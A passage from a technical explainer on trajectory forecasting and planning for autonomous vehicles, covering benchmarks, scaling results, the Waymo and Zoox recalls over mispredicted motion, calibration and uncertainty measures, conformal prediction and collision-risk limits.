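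When the self-driving car is A, its planner needs a conditional forecast of what B will do if A goes first. In the recorded data, B always gives way in this case. However, human drivers in A's position mostly went first when B had already left them a gap, so B may not give way if the self-driving car pushes in without one.

Seff and colleagues used two cars in a queue to show how predicting one car's motion from another's can go wrong. The rear car sets off after the front car does, so the two movements occur together in the data. A model given the rear car's whole future path can then predict that the front car will move off whenever the rear car does, and a planner using that prediction could treat driving into the stationary car ahead as safe. MotionLM's conditional forecasts remove this error by letting each road user respond only to what others have already done, although hidden causes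 such as a driver's wave can still cause wrong forecasts.

In the researchers' own tests, the flawed kind of conditioning improved the main accuracy score by 8.2% over marginal forecasts, compared with 3.7% for the kind that respects the order of time. Seeing one car's future helps predict what the other one did, even when the first car's movement didn't cause the second's.

### How researchers score forecasts

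Waymo's *Motion Prediction* benchmark, one of the most widely used, supplies one second of history and asks for the next eight. A model may submit several paths for each road user, usually six, each with a confidence score. Several measures then compare them with the recorded path:

- minADE is the distance to the true path averaged over time, for whichever submitted path comes closest.
- minFDE is the same distance at the final moment only.
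- The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no submitted path ends close enough to the truth. The tolerance depends on speed, and for someone moving slower than 1.4 m/s it is half of what it is for a vehicle above 11 m/s.
- Mean average precision, or mAP, checks whether the paths with high confidence are the ones that come close enough. It averages over eight kinds of movement, such as turning left or standing still, so that the many cars driving straight do not dominate. "Soft" mAP does not penalise a second path that is also close enough.

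Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* benchmark tests joint forecasts by requiring a single submitted future to be right about both road users. This is much harder than forecasting each road user separately. MotionLM missed in 11% of cases when it forecast road users singly and in 41% when it forecast pairs, yet it still ranked first among pair forecasters at the time.

The first three measures are best-of-*k* scores, which use only the predicted path nearest to the actual one, out of *k*, and ignore its probability. Suppose two models submit the same three paths for the pedestrian at the kerb. One assigns the probabilities from the table above, and the other reverses them, with 5% on waiting and 80% on running. She waits, and ends up 0.1 m from where she stood.

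| Score | 80% waits, 5% runs | 5% waits, 80% runs |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Miss | No | No |
| Likelihood loss | 0.0 | 2.8 |

A car using the second model would brake hard for nearly everyone on the pavement. Some benchmarks therefore add (1 − *p*)² to minFDE, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the closest path. This penalty would be 0.04 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

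Mean average precision would also distinguish the two models, but it depends only on how the confidence scores rank. Halving every score would not change it, and Waymo does not require the scores to sum to 1. A planner that slows down when a probability exceeds 10% needs that probability to be accurate.

Averaging the distance over all the paths, weighted by probability, is another possible fix, but it rewards overconfidence. Ignoring the spread around each path, a forecast that gives the true probabilities for the pedestrian has an expected error of 1.8 m after three seconds, while one that puts 100% on waiting has an expected error of 1.1 m. The likelihood loss avoids this because a model that put 100% on waiting would get a very large penalty the first time someone walked.

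### What more data and larger models buy

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how Waymo's forecasts improve with model size. They used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million training examples. They trained 84 MotionLM models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model forecast the motion of eight road users together over the next 11 seconds.

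The loss fell as a power of the computation used for training, as it does for language models. To get the best result from a given amount of computation, the number of parameters should grow as computation to the power 0.63 and the number of examples as computation to the power 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best forecasting models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, which helps because a car has to run them many times a second.

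The amount of data limits how large a model is worth training. Seff and colleagues found that, on Waymo's public dataset of 1.1 million examples, a MotionLM with 27 million parameters memorised its training data, and its predictions missed more often than those of a version with 9 million.

Forecast distances also improved with scale, as did driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each model to steer the car and ran it through 30-second scenes, some with simulated road users that reacted to the car. Larger models failed in fewer scenes. However, a failure meant either a collision or much more or much less progress than the human driver had made, and the study reports only the total. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the human driver's pace more closely.

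A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the loss better than one that keeps falling. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this floor comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. It could also reflect real randomness in what people do. If so, no amount of training will let the model predict with certainty whether a particular pedestrian is about to step out, and the car will still have to choose a speed that suits both possibilities.

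According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but researchers can still submit to its leaderboards. A newer benchmark, *SIREN-Bench* (2026), covers encounters with emergency vehicles.

### Planners that produce no forecast

An end-to-end network can plan the car's own path without predicting how other road users will move, as does the planner that Baniodeh and colleagues tested in simulation. It takes in the tracks, the map and a rough route, then samples 128 possible paths for the car alone. It follows the path with the smallest average distance to the others, with a bonus for progress.

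This avoids the trouble with averages, because the chosen path is always one that the model sampled. But it works like a majority vote. Suppose the 128 paths form two tight groups, with 90 holding their speed past the pedestrian and 38 braking. If the gap between the groups is d, a path in the larger group is on average about 0.3d from the other paths, while a braking path is about 0.7d away. So the car holds its speed, and the 30% of samples that braked have no effect on the choice.

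*VL-DPO* (2026) adapts a MotionLM-type model in a similar way. Its developers first trained the model to forecast many road users, then retrained it to forecast only the self-driving car, five seconds ahead. The model outputs 12 paths, which the developers scored against the preferences of human raters. They report separate scores for the most likely path and for the average over all 12, so the probabilities affect which path counts as the model's choice.

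In both systems, the spread of the paths carries some information about uncertainty. If a third of the paths include braking, human drivers have braked about a third of the time in similar scenes. But that fraction depends on both the chance that the pedestrian steps out and how cautious drivers are when someone is standing there, so an engineer cannot compare it with how often pedestrians step out.

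Waymo's published design for its taxis keeps more than this, because a separate layer checks each path against the objects the model has found. The pedestrian may move, so this layer still needs a forecast of where she will be in three seconds or a rule about how far she could get.

### Two recalls over wrong forecasts

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane. It was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed, both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

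The filing says that the software may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Neither document gives the forecast, but the model probably predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it pointed. Vehicles nearly always do, so a model trained on traffic learns to predict this. The pickup moved in a different direction because the tow truck determined its path. A marginal forecast for the pickup alone would miss the tow truck's influence. If none of the forecast's modes contained the true path, changing their probabilities could not have corrected the error.

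The pickup had been moving steadily along the road at an angle, so assuming that it would carry on as before would probably have given a better forecast. The second collision also shows that errors repeat across a fleet, since both cars ran the same software and met the same scene, whereas two human drivers might have misjudged the pickup independently.

On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty taxi run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The taxi's software expected the car to keep going, but it stopped, and the taxi hit it. No one was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox filed for 270 vehicles, says the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would enter the lane.

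Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. At that speed, the formula from the first section gives a stopping distance of about 49 m with firm braking and 29 m in an emergency stop, so the car has little time to correct a wrong forecast. Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed driverless operation in areas with lower maximum speeds, and it updated all its vehicles by 17 April.

In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, Zoox said that the taxi expected the car to proceed, so it slowed and steered to the right, then braked hard when the car stopped. Zoox described the car as "quickly approaching" in the statement, but wrote in its filing that the car encroached "incrementally". In either case, the manoeuvre made sense only if the car kept moving. Slowing down gave the taxi more time, but steering right took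 it towards the place where the car would be if it stopped.

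## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Zoox blamed its Las Vegas crash on an "inaccurately confident prediction", but a single crash can't show that a probability was wrong. If the software correctly gives drivers a 90% chance of pulling out, about one in ten will still stay put. Engineers can test that probability only by collecting many 90% forecasts and counting how often the driver pulled out.

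Forecasts are calibrated if events come true as often as their probabilities imply. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the condition as:

*P*(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Here *Ŷ* is the predicted outcome, *Y* is what happened, and *P̂* is the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its prediction. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct. A model that is right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 99% is fairly accurate but badly calibrated.

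### Measuring calibration

Suppose the software has estimated the probability that each of 1,000 people standing at a kerb would step out. Engineers can group the people by estimated probability and count how many in each group stepped out.

| Forecast chance of stepping out | People | Stepped out | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 40% | 150 | 45 | 30% |
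| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A reliability curve plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability, and perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. This curve lies above the diagonal for low forecasts and below it for high ones, so the software is overconfident at both ends. Among people it forecasts will almost certainly wait, the share who step out is twice the forecast.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed share, weighted by the number of people in each group:

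0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.7 percentage points

*Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) lists this measure for movement forecasts alongside the likelihood loss, which the previous section used for training. A program can do well on one and poorly on the other. Of the 1,000 people, 139 stepped out, so a program that gave everyone a 13.9% chance would be perfectly calibrated on this group. But it would be useless, because the car would treat someone leaning into the road the same as someone reading a newspaper.

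| Forecasts | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's own | 87.1% | 5.7 points | 0.348 |
| 13.9% for everyone | 86.1% | 0 | 0.403 |
| The software's, corrected | 87.1% | 0 | 0.326 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the three. The likelihood loss is lowest for forecasts that are calibrated and also separate likely crossers from unlikely ones.

The corrected forecasts replace 2% with 4%, 10% with 20%, and so on. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes this kind of correction, which adjusts the model's outputs using data held back from training and leaves the model unchanged. Another approach penalizes poor calibration during training. The zero in the last row makes the correction look better than it is, because it was measured on the same people whose data were used to calculate the correction.

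Expected calibration error also gives little weight to small probabilities. The 2% group adds only 1.2 points to the total, although its actual risk is 4%, double the forecast. Because of that error, a planner that slows at 3% would not slow for the 600 of the 1,000 people who are in this group. Smaller probabilities are hard to check. If the software correctly gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1% chance of stepping out, there is still a 37% chance that none of them does.

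If a two-dimensional bell curve correctly describes the uncertainty in a forecast position, the true position should fall within one standard deviation 39% of the time, within two 86% of the time and within three 99% of the time. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, checked this on recorded pedestrians. For Social-LSTM, a well-known forecasting model trained with the likelihood loss, the shares averaged about 54%, 78% and 89%. The one-standard-deviation region was too large and the three-standard-deviation region was too small, so about 11% of positions fell outside the larger region instead of the expected 1%.

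The researchers blame the likelihood loss, because training can reduce it by moving the predicted position closer to the truth without learning a sensible spread. When they replaced it with a loss that compares all the shares with their ideal values, the outer share rose to about 94%.

A planner usually needs the probability of a collision, which combines several forecasts and can be less well calibrated than they are. *CoSel* (2026) is a driving system that can add detections from roadside sensors to the car's own. In simulated towns, its expected calibration error was 0.8 points for the probabilities of different movements, 2.6 points for whether an object existed, and 7.3 points for the risk of hitting something on a given path. Contact occurred 24% of the time when the predicted risk was 35%, and 57% of the time when it was 75%.

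Those mistakes make a car too cautious, but the mistakes at low predicted risk were more dangerous. When the system used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit something. Adding roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%, which suggests many of these contacts involved objects the car had not detected. The test replayed recorded traffic, which couldn't brake for the car, so some contacts might not have happened on a real road.

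### Does better calibration mean better driving?

In February 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether the probabilities can be trusted. They used two nearly identical forecasting models, HAICU and Trajectron++, but only HAICU can take class probabilities as input. Both models output a Gaussian mixture for each road user.

For every road user and mode, the shared planner draws an ellipse meant to contain the road user's centre with a chosen probability, enlarges it to allow for the vehicles' size, and plans around it. An ellipse that is too small leaves out places the car should avoid, and one that is too large rules out a usable path.

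The researchers tested the planner in closed loop on nuPlan, a public benchmark, so the planner's choices changed what happened next, and other road users reacted to the car. For comparison, the researchers added a model that assumes everyone keeps their current velocity, with a fixed typical error of 14 cm at every moment. The forecast error below is minADE over five sampled paths, and the driving score is nuPlan's overall score, with its standard error.

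| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, 3 s | 0.33 m | 0.38 m | 0.57 m |
| Driving score, 3 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Forecast error, 8 s | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Likelihood loss, 8 s | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1,720 |
| Expected calibration error, 8 s | 13 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| Driving score, 8 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

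HAICU's forecasts were less accurate than Trajectron++'s at both horizons, but the car drove better with them. At 8 seconds the driving scores differ by 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At 3 seconds the difference is 0.08, only slightly larger than its standard error, so the two models could be equally good. These standard errors treat the runs as independent, but all the models drove the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might have been more precise.

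Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole distribution matters more for this kind of planner than the accuracy of its best path, but the constant-velocity model's results make that hard to accept as a general rule. That model has by far the worst likelihood loss, because it assigns an uncertainty of only 14 cm to a car's position eight seconds ahead, while its forecast is typically metres off. Yet it beat Trajectron++ at 8 seconds and scored within the margin of error of HAICU. The researchers point out that many nuPlan scenes contain road users who keep a nearly constant velocity. Frequent replanning probably helps too, since it replaces a bad eight-second forecast before most of it matters.

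The claim that HAICU is better calibrated than Trajectron++ also depends on the measure. HAICU had a lower likelihood loss and narrower distributions, but its expected calibration error was the same at 8 seconds and slightly worse at 3 seconds (19 points against 17). As in the kerb example, a lower likelihood loss can come from separating cases better rather than from better calibration.

The driving test also doesn't show how much class probabilities help, because nuPlan doesn't supply them, so HAICU was tested without the information that was meant to set it apart. On the dataset that does include class probabilities, HAICU was the more accurate model, with a 3-second error of 0.63 m against 0.72 m.

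The group then multiplied the covariances by factors from 1/4 to 5 before passing them to the planner. A factor of 4 doubles the width of each ellipse.

| Covariance factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Driving score, Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

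The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.06, so HAICU's best score, at a factor of 1/3, is indistinguishable from its unscaled score. The researchers nevertheless take the best score as a sign that the model's forecasts are too cautious. The fall from 0.77 to 0.64 is a little over two standard errors, but that overstates the evidence because it compares the best of eight results with one of the worst.

Wider ellipses didn't clearly make the car safer either. With HAICU, the average time to collision, a measure of the car's safety margin, was 2.3 seconds at a scaling factor of 1/4, 3.2 seconds unscaled and 2.0 seconds at a scaling factor of 5, with errors of about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds.

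HAICU led Trajectron++ at every scaling factor, by 0.13 to 0.23, so the difference probably lies in where the models place their modes and how they shape them, which a single multiplier can't fix. Shah and colleagues give an example in which Trajectron++ missed the possibility that a car behind would turn right, and larger ellipses around the wrong positions would have helped little.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues ran a second test in which a simulated robot crossed crowds of recorded pedestrians. On one small dataset, their new loss raised a forecasting model's average error from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, while the robot's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. That is about five more successes in 44 runs, and the trips took twice as long. Across their 16 comparisons of the old and new losses, the success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The rate tended to rise where calibration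 improved a lot.

### Not knowing the person and not knowing the scene

Good calibration in familiar places doesn't always carry over fully to a new one. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also trained a model on three places and tested it in a fourth. In the new place, the average gap between the intended and actual shares rose from 11 to 20 points with the usual loss, and from 6 to 15 with theirs.

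Researchers therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. *UfM* (2026), a paper on estimating distance from camera images, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more training can't reduce and epistemic uncertainty as the part that it can. The randomness in whether a pedestrian steps out is aleatoric. If the pedestrian is directing traffic around a burst water main, the model may have no relevant training data, in which case its epistemic uncertainty is high and any probability it gives is a guess.

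One way to estimate ignorance is to make several predictions for the same situation and measure how much they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting settings. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time.

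Suppose five models forecast the chance that someone steps out:

| Scene | Five forecasts | Average | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kerb | 18%, 19%, 20%, 21%, 22% | 20% | 1.4 points |
| Burst water main | 2%, 5%, 20%, 33%, 40% | 20% | 15 points |

A planner that receives only the average would behave identically in both scenes.

Ensembles need a lot of computing and memory, because each member has to be trained, stored and run on every scene separately. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, timed an ensemble at 38.7 milliseconds and dropout at 29.4, both large parts of the car's 100-millisecond cycle. The members can also make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the same ordinary traffic would probably all have misjudged the towed pickup in Phoenix.

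Measuring how far a scene lies from the training data takes less computation. Engineers fit a statistical model to the network's internal activity on training scenes, and treat activity that is improbable under that model as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether this predicts when an end-to-end planner called VAD will fail. They counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's, or hit something the human had avoided. VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 test frames.

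Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Two distance measures scored 0.50 and 0.53. A small network trained to recognise failures from the planner's internal activity scored 0.84. Another, given only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path, scored 0.90. When the researchers discarded the 20% of frames that this second network rated most suspicious, the failure rate fell from 31% to 17%.

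Unfamiliar scenes are evidently not the same as difficult ones. A planner can fail at an ordinary sharp turn and do well on an odd-looking but empty street. However, in another test by Advani and colleagues, on a network that draws lane maps, distance from the training data predicted errors moderately well, with scores of 0.64 to 0.73.

The trained monitors did much worse, scoring about 0.70, when predicting whether the planned path would pass within 1 m of another road user. The test scenes also came from the same dataset as the training scenes, and no car drove the planned paths. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the monitors can predict a kind of failure that is missing from the training data.

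A third approach is to check the forecasts as the car drives. A second after each forecast, the car can compare a road user's actual position with the predicted one. Single errors are normal, so a monitor tracks how they add up. In a simplified version where errors are usually about 0.5 m, the monitor adds each error minus 1 m to a running total that can't fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 2 m. Errors of 0.4, 0.6, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.9 m give totals of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3 m, so the alarm comes on at the third large error.

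Guo and Su found that prediction errors are higher in some stretches of driving than in others, even when nothing unfamiliar is present. High-error states made up between 6% and 42% of the data, depending on the model and dataset. A single threshold for detecting a shift is therefore too sensitive in a busy city centre or too slow on a highway, so their 2025 monitor estimates the current state and adjusts the threshold. It detected a shift after 8 to 12 steps, depending on how much information the researchers gave it about the shift in advance. If a step is a tenth of a second, a car at 13 m/s travels 11 to 16 m in that time.

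The false-alarm rate in that test was about 3.5%, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm about every 29 steps. In simulated sequences of errors, the same monitor did far better, with a delay of about 11 steps and roughly one false alarm every 2,200 steps.

Guo and Su (2026) present a newer monitor in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect a change in how often forecasts switch between good and bad. With the threshold set to catch 95% of shifts, it flagged 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed urban traffic and 39% in dense urban traffic. The best earlier method flagged between 36% and 51%.

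These rates are too high for a car that slows down at every alarm. If one stretch of driving in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a false-alarm rate of 24% produces about 240 false alarms for each real one. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more shifts or catches them later.

The shifts were also artificial. The researchers moved recorded paths by 0.5 m on average and at most 1 m, which was enough to raise forecast errors by 148%. A real unfamiliar scene, such as a construction zone, could be easier or harder to detect. Since this kind of monitor works from errors, it can't warn the car before the first bad forecast.

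### Conformal prediction

A method that skips the question of why a forecast might be wrong is conformal prediction. It uses past errors to draw a region that will contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. The model can be of any kind, and the errors needn't follow a bell curve. To cover a road user's position three seconds ahead with a failure rate of 10%:

1. Collect 99 recorded cases that played no part in training the model.
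2. For each case, measure the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
3. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest as the radius.
5. Draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast.

The rank is ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉, where *N* is the number of past errors, *δ* is the failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The formula uses *N* + 1 because the new error is counted with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

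With too few past errors, the method fails visibly by giving an infinite radius. With eight, for example, it would need the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist.

Without a model of the errors, the region is often large. Suppose the software forecasts only that the pedestrian at the kerb will wait. In the earlier example, 80% of people wait, 15% walk across and 5% run. With a failure rate of 25%, the radius is under 0.6 m. With a failure rate of 10%, the 90th smallest error belongs to someone who walked, so the radius is about 4.6 m. That circle covers the car's entire lane and just as much of the pavement behind her.

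A planner also needs the guarantee to hold at every time step and for every road user. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) does this by dividing the allowed failure rate among them. With a total of 5% and 30 time steps, each step gets 0.17%, which requires at least 599 past prediction errors. Dividing the rate among 40 moving obstacles as well raises the minimum to 23,999.

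The same guarantee holds for good and bad forecasts, but bad ones give larger circles. Yang and colleagues simulated a robot among 40 moving obstacles, using either an accurate forecasting model or a less accurate one that needs less computation. With 60 milliseconds per cycle for forecasting, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 97% of runs with the accurate model and 96% with the less accurate one, but it took about 15% more steps with the less accurate model.

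*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the method to vehicles in nuPlan over eight seconds. With a target failure rate of 10%, the predicted regions at intersections contained the true path 92% of the time. They averaged 691 m², about the size of a square 26 m on each side. In normal driving, the regions averaged 96 m² and contained the true path 97% of the time.

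The group calibrated each kind of scene separately because the basic guarantee holds only on average. If intersections made up 15% of the data, a single radius could cover 95% of cases on ordinary roads and 62% at intersections and still reach 90% overall.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that the method adjusts forecasts afterwards without improving them, and uses data that could have gone into training. Losing that training data matters most when the dataset is small. For a company with millions of recorded miles, an assumption behind the guarantee is the more serious weakness.

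### When the guarantee fails

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. A new kind of scene breaks this assumption. The small shifts in Guo and Su's 2026 experiment made forecast errors about 2.5 times as large on average. If errors follow a bell curve and all of them grow by that factor, a circle that used to contain the true position 90% of the time will contain it only about 31% of the time. The calculation does not detect this change, because the radius still comes from the old errors.

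Errors from a single drive cause a milder version of the problem. Consecutive forecasts for one pedestrian tend to be wrong in the same way, so 99 of them provide much less information than forecasts for 99 different pedestrians.

The planner's own behaviour can break the assumption too. Yang and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect the obstacles, but pedestrians respond to cars. Suppose engineers collect prediction errors while human drivers pass the kerb at 13 m/s, and the automated car then slows to 8 m/s because its circles overlap the lane. Some people will step out because the car has slowed. The forecasts were accurate for the recorded drivers, but the radius may now be too small because the car's caution has changed how people behave.

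Adaptive versions adjust the radius while the car drives. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple one in 2021, which updates the failure rate used to choose the rank:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *m*ₜ)

Here *δ* is the target failure rate, *a*ₜ is the rate in use at step *t*, *m*ₜ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.01, each miss lowers *a* by 0.9 percentage points, which enlarges the region, and each success raises it by 0.1 points, which shrinks it. Nine successes offset one miss, so *a* has no net change when 10% of the predictions miss.

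If *a* starts at 10%, eleven misses in a row reduce it to 0.1%. With 99 past errors, the formula requires the 100th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the region becomes infinite. The car gets no usable forecast and must rely on other rules.

The method needs no exchangeability. Adding up all the changes over *T* steps gives:

number of misses = *δT* + (*a*₁ − *a*ₜₒₜ) / *γ*

where *a*₁ is the starting rate and *a*ₜₒₜ is the rate after the last step. Since an infinite region can't miss, *a* never falls below −*γ*. With these settings, there can be at most eleven misses more than the 10% target, whatever the road users do and however strange the scene. In 1,000 forecasts, that is at most 111 misses.

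This guarantee limits the total number of misses but puts no useful limit on how many occur in the next few seconds. Each correction also comes late, because the software has to wait three seconds to find out whether a three-second forecast missed. A long run of successes on a quiet street gradually shrinks the regions. If the car then turns into a construction zone, its regions are too small, and nearly all of the 111 permitted misses could happen there in a row.

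## Turning predictions into a risk limit

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, the planner needs a rule for deciding what speed is too risky when driving past the pedestrian at the kerb. It can weigh average harm against delay, cap the probability of a collision, cap the average severity of the worst outcomes, or accept only plans that stay safe whatever she does within assumed physical limits.

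### The pedestrian, with timing added

In the earlier forecast, the pedestrian waits with a probability of 80% and crosses with a probability of 20%. To compare the rules, we also need to know when she might cross. Suppose the 20% is spread evenly over the three seconds before the car would reach her, so the chance that she sets off is 6.7% per second. The lane starts half a metre from her feet, and she takes half a second to reach it. The car holds a speed *v* until she sets off, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². We treat the whole lane as the car's path and assume that she stays in the lane once she enters it.

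If she sets off less than half a second before the car arrives, its front has passed before she reaches the lane. The car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/16 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.5 + *v*/16 seconds at speed *v*, so it stops in time if she sets off earlier than that. In the *v*/16 seconds between those two moments, it hits her:

*P*(collision) = (0.20 / 3) × (*v* / 16) = *v*/240

That is 5.4% at 13 m/s and 3.3% at 8 m/s. The average impact speed is two thirds of *v*. Most real pedestrians step out far less often than this, so a car wouldn't normally need to drive as slowly as the speeds below.

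### Expected cost

A planner can give every outcome a cost and choose the plan with the lowest average:

minimise E[*C*] = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*C*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* and *C*ᵢ is its cost. The planner that Shah and colleagues tested averages over the modes this way only for leaving the reference route and for abrupt changes of speed. It uses a separate limit for collisions.

In the pedestrian example, we add the time the car takes to cover the 40 m to a penalty *w* for each unit of squared impact speed. The average total is 40/*v* + *wv*³/480, which is lowest at *v* = (6400/*w*)^¼. If an impact at 10 m/s counts as much as 100 seconds of delay, the best speed is 8.9 m/s. It falls to 3.7 m/s if the impact counts as much as an hour of delay, and to 1.6 m/s if it counts as much as a day.

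If a rule weighs the risk of injury against delay, somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay an injury is worth. Such a rule also has no upper limit on risk, because a large enough saving in time can outweigh any danger.

Averages can hide rare disasters too. Suppose one plan scores 10 points in 19 of 20 sampled futures and −50 in the other, while a more cautious plan scores 6 in all of them. The first plan has the better average, 7 points. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), an end-to-end driving system, subtracts a multiple of the gap between the average and the worst few outcomes. With a multiple of 0.1, and counting only the single worst future, the first plan drops by 5.7 points to 1.3, below the cautious plan's 6. The system also subtracts a penalty when outcomes vary a lot.

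### Chance constraints

A chance constraint allows a plan only if its estimated collision probability stays below a set limit:

*P*(collision) ≤ *δ*

For the pedestrian, this gives *v* ≤ 240*δ*, so a 5% limit allows 12 m/s and a 1% limit allows 2.4 m/s. The rule doesn't account for how bad a collision would be. At 12 m/s, the collisions allowed under the 5% limit happen at 8 m/s (18 mph) on average.

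A chance constraint, unlike an expected cost, can rule out every available plan. The robot in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) chooses among nine actions, gives a very high cost to any with a collision probability above 1%, and stops if all nine exceed that limit.

Many planners don't compute the collision probability for each candidate path. They turn the limit into a keep-out region, an area that the centre of the self-driving car must avoid. Shah and colleagues derive one for a Gaussian forecast. Suppose a mode puts another car's centre at *μ*, with covariance *Σ*. The squared distance of a point *y* from *μ*, measured in standard deviations, is:

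*d*² = (*y* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*y* − *μ*)

In two dimensions, the true centre's *d*² is the sum of two squared standard normal variables, so the probability that it stays below a value *β* is 1 − exp(−*β*/2). An ellipse that contains the centre with probability *p* therefore needs:

*β* = −2 ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 95%, *β* is 5.99, and the ellipse extends √5.99 = 2.45 standard deviations from *μ*.

Next, the planner allows for the size of the vehicles. Two cars of equal size that face the same way overlap when their centres are less than one car length apart along the road and less than one car width apart across it. The self-driving car's centre must therefore stay out of a rectangle two car lengths long and two car widths wide, centred on the other car. Placing this rectangle around every point of the ellipse gives the keep-out region. If the self-driving car's centre stays outside this region,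 the cars can collide only when the other car's centre is outside the ellipse, which has a probability of 1 − *p*.

For cars 5 m long and 2 m wide, with typical forecast errors of 1 m along the road and 0.3 m across it, the 95% region extends 5 + 2.45 × 1 = 7.45 m ahead of and behind the predicted centre, and 2 + 2.45 × 0.3 ≈ 2.7 m to each side.

This region, which Shah and colleagues call the smallest that gives the guarantee, is larger than a 5% limit on collisions requires. It is the smallest that avoids every position in the ellipse, but a car at its side edge collides only if the forecast is off by more than 2.45 standard deviations in that one direction, which has a probability of about 0.7%.

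Their planner also applies the limit within every mode, regardless of the mode's probability. A 5% chance that the pedestrian runs across therefore rules out as much road as an 80% chance would. This protects the car against errors in the mode probabilities but makes it drive more cautiously.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share *α* of outcomes. For a continuous loss *L*:

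CVaR = E[*L* | *L* ≥ VaR]

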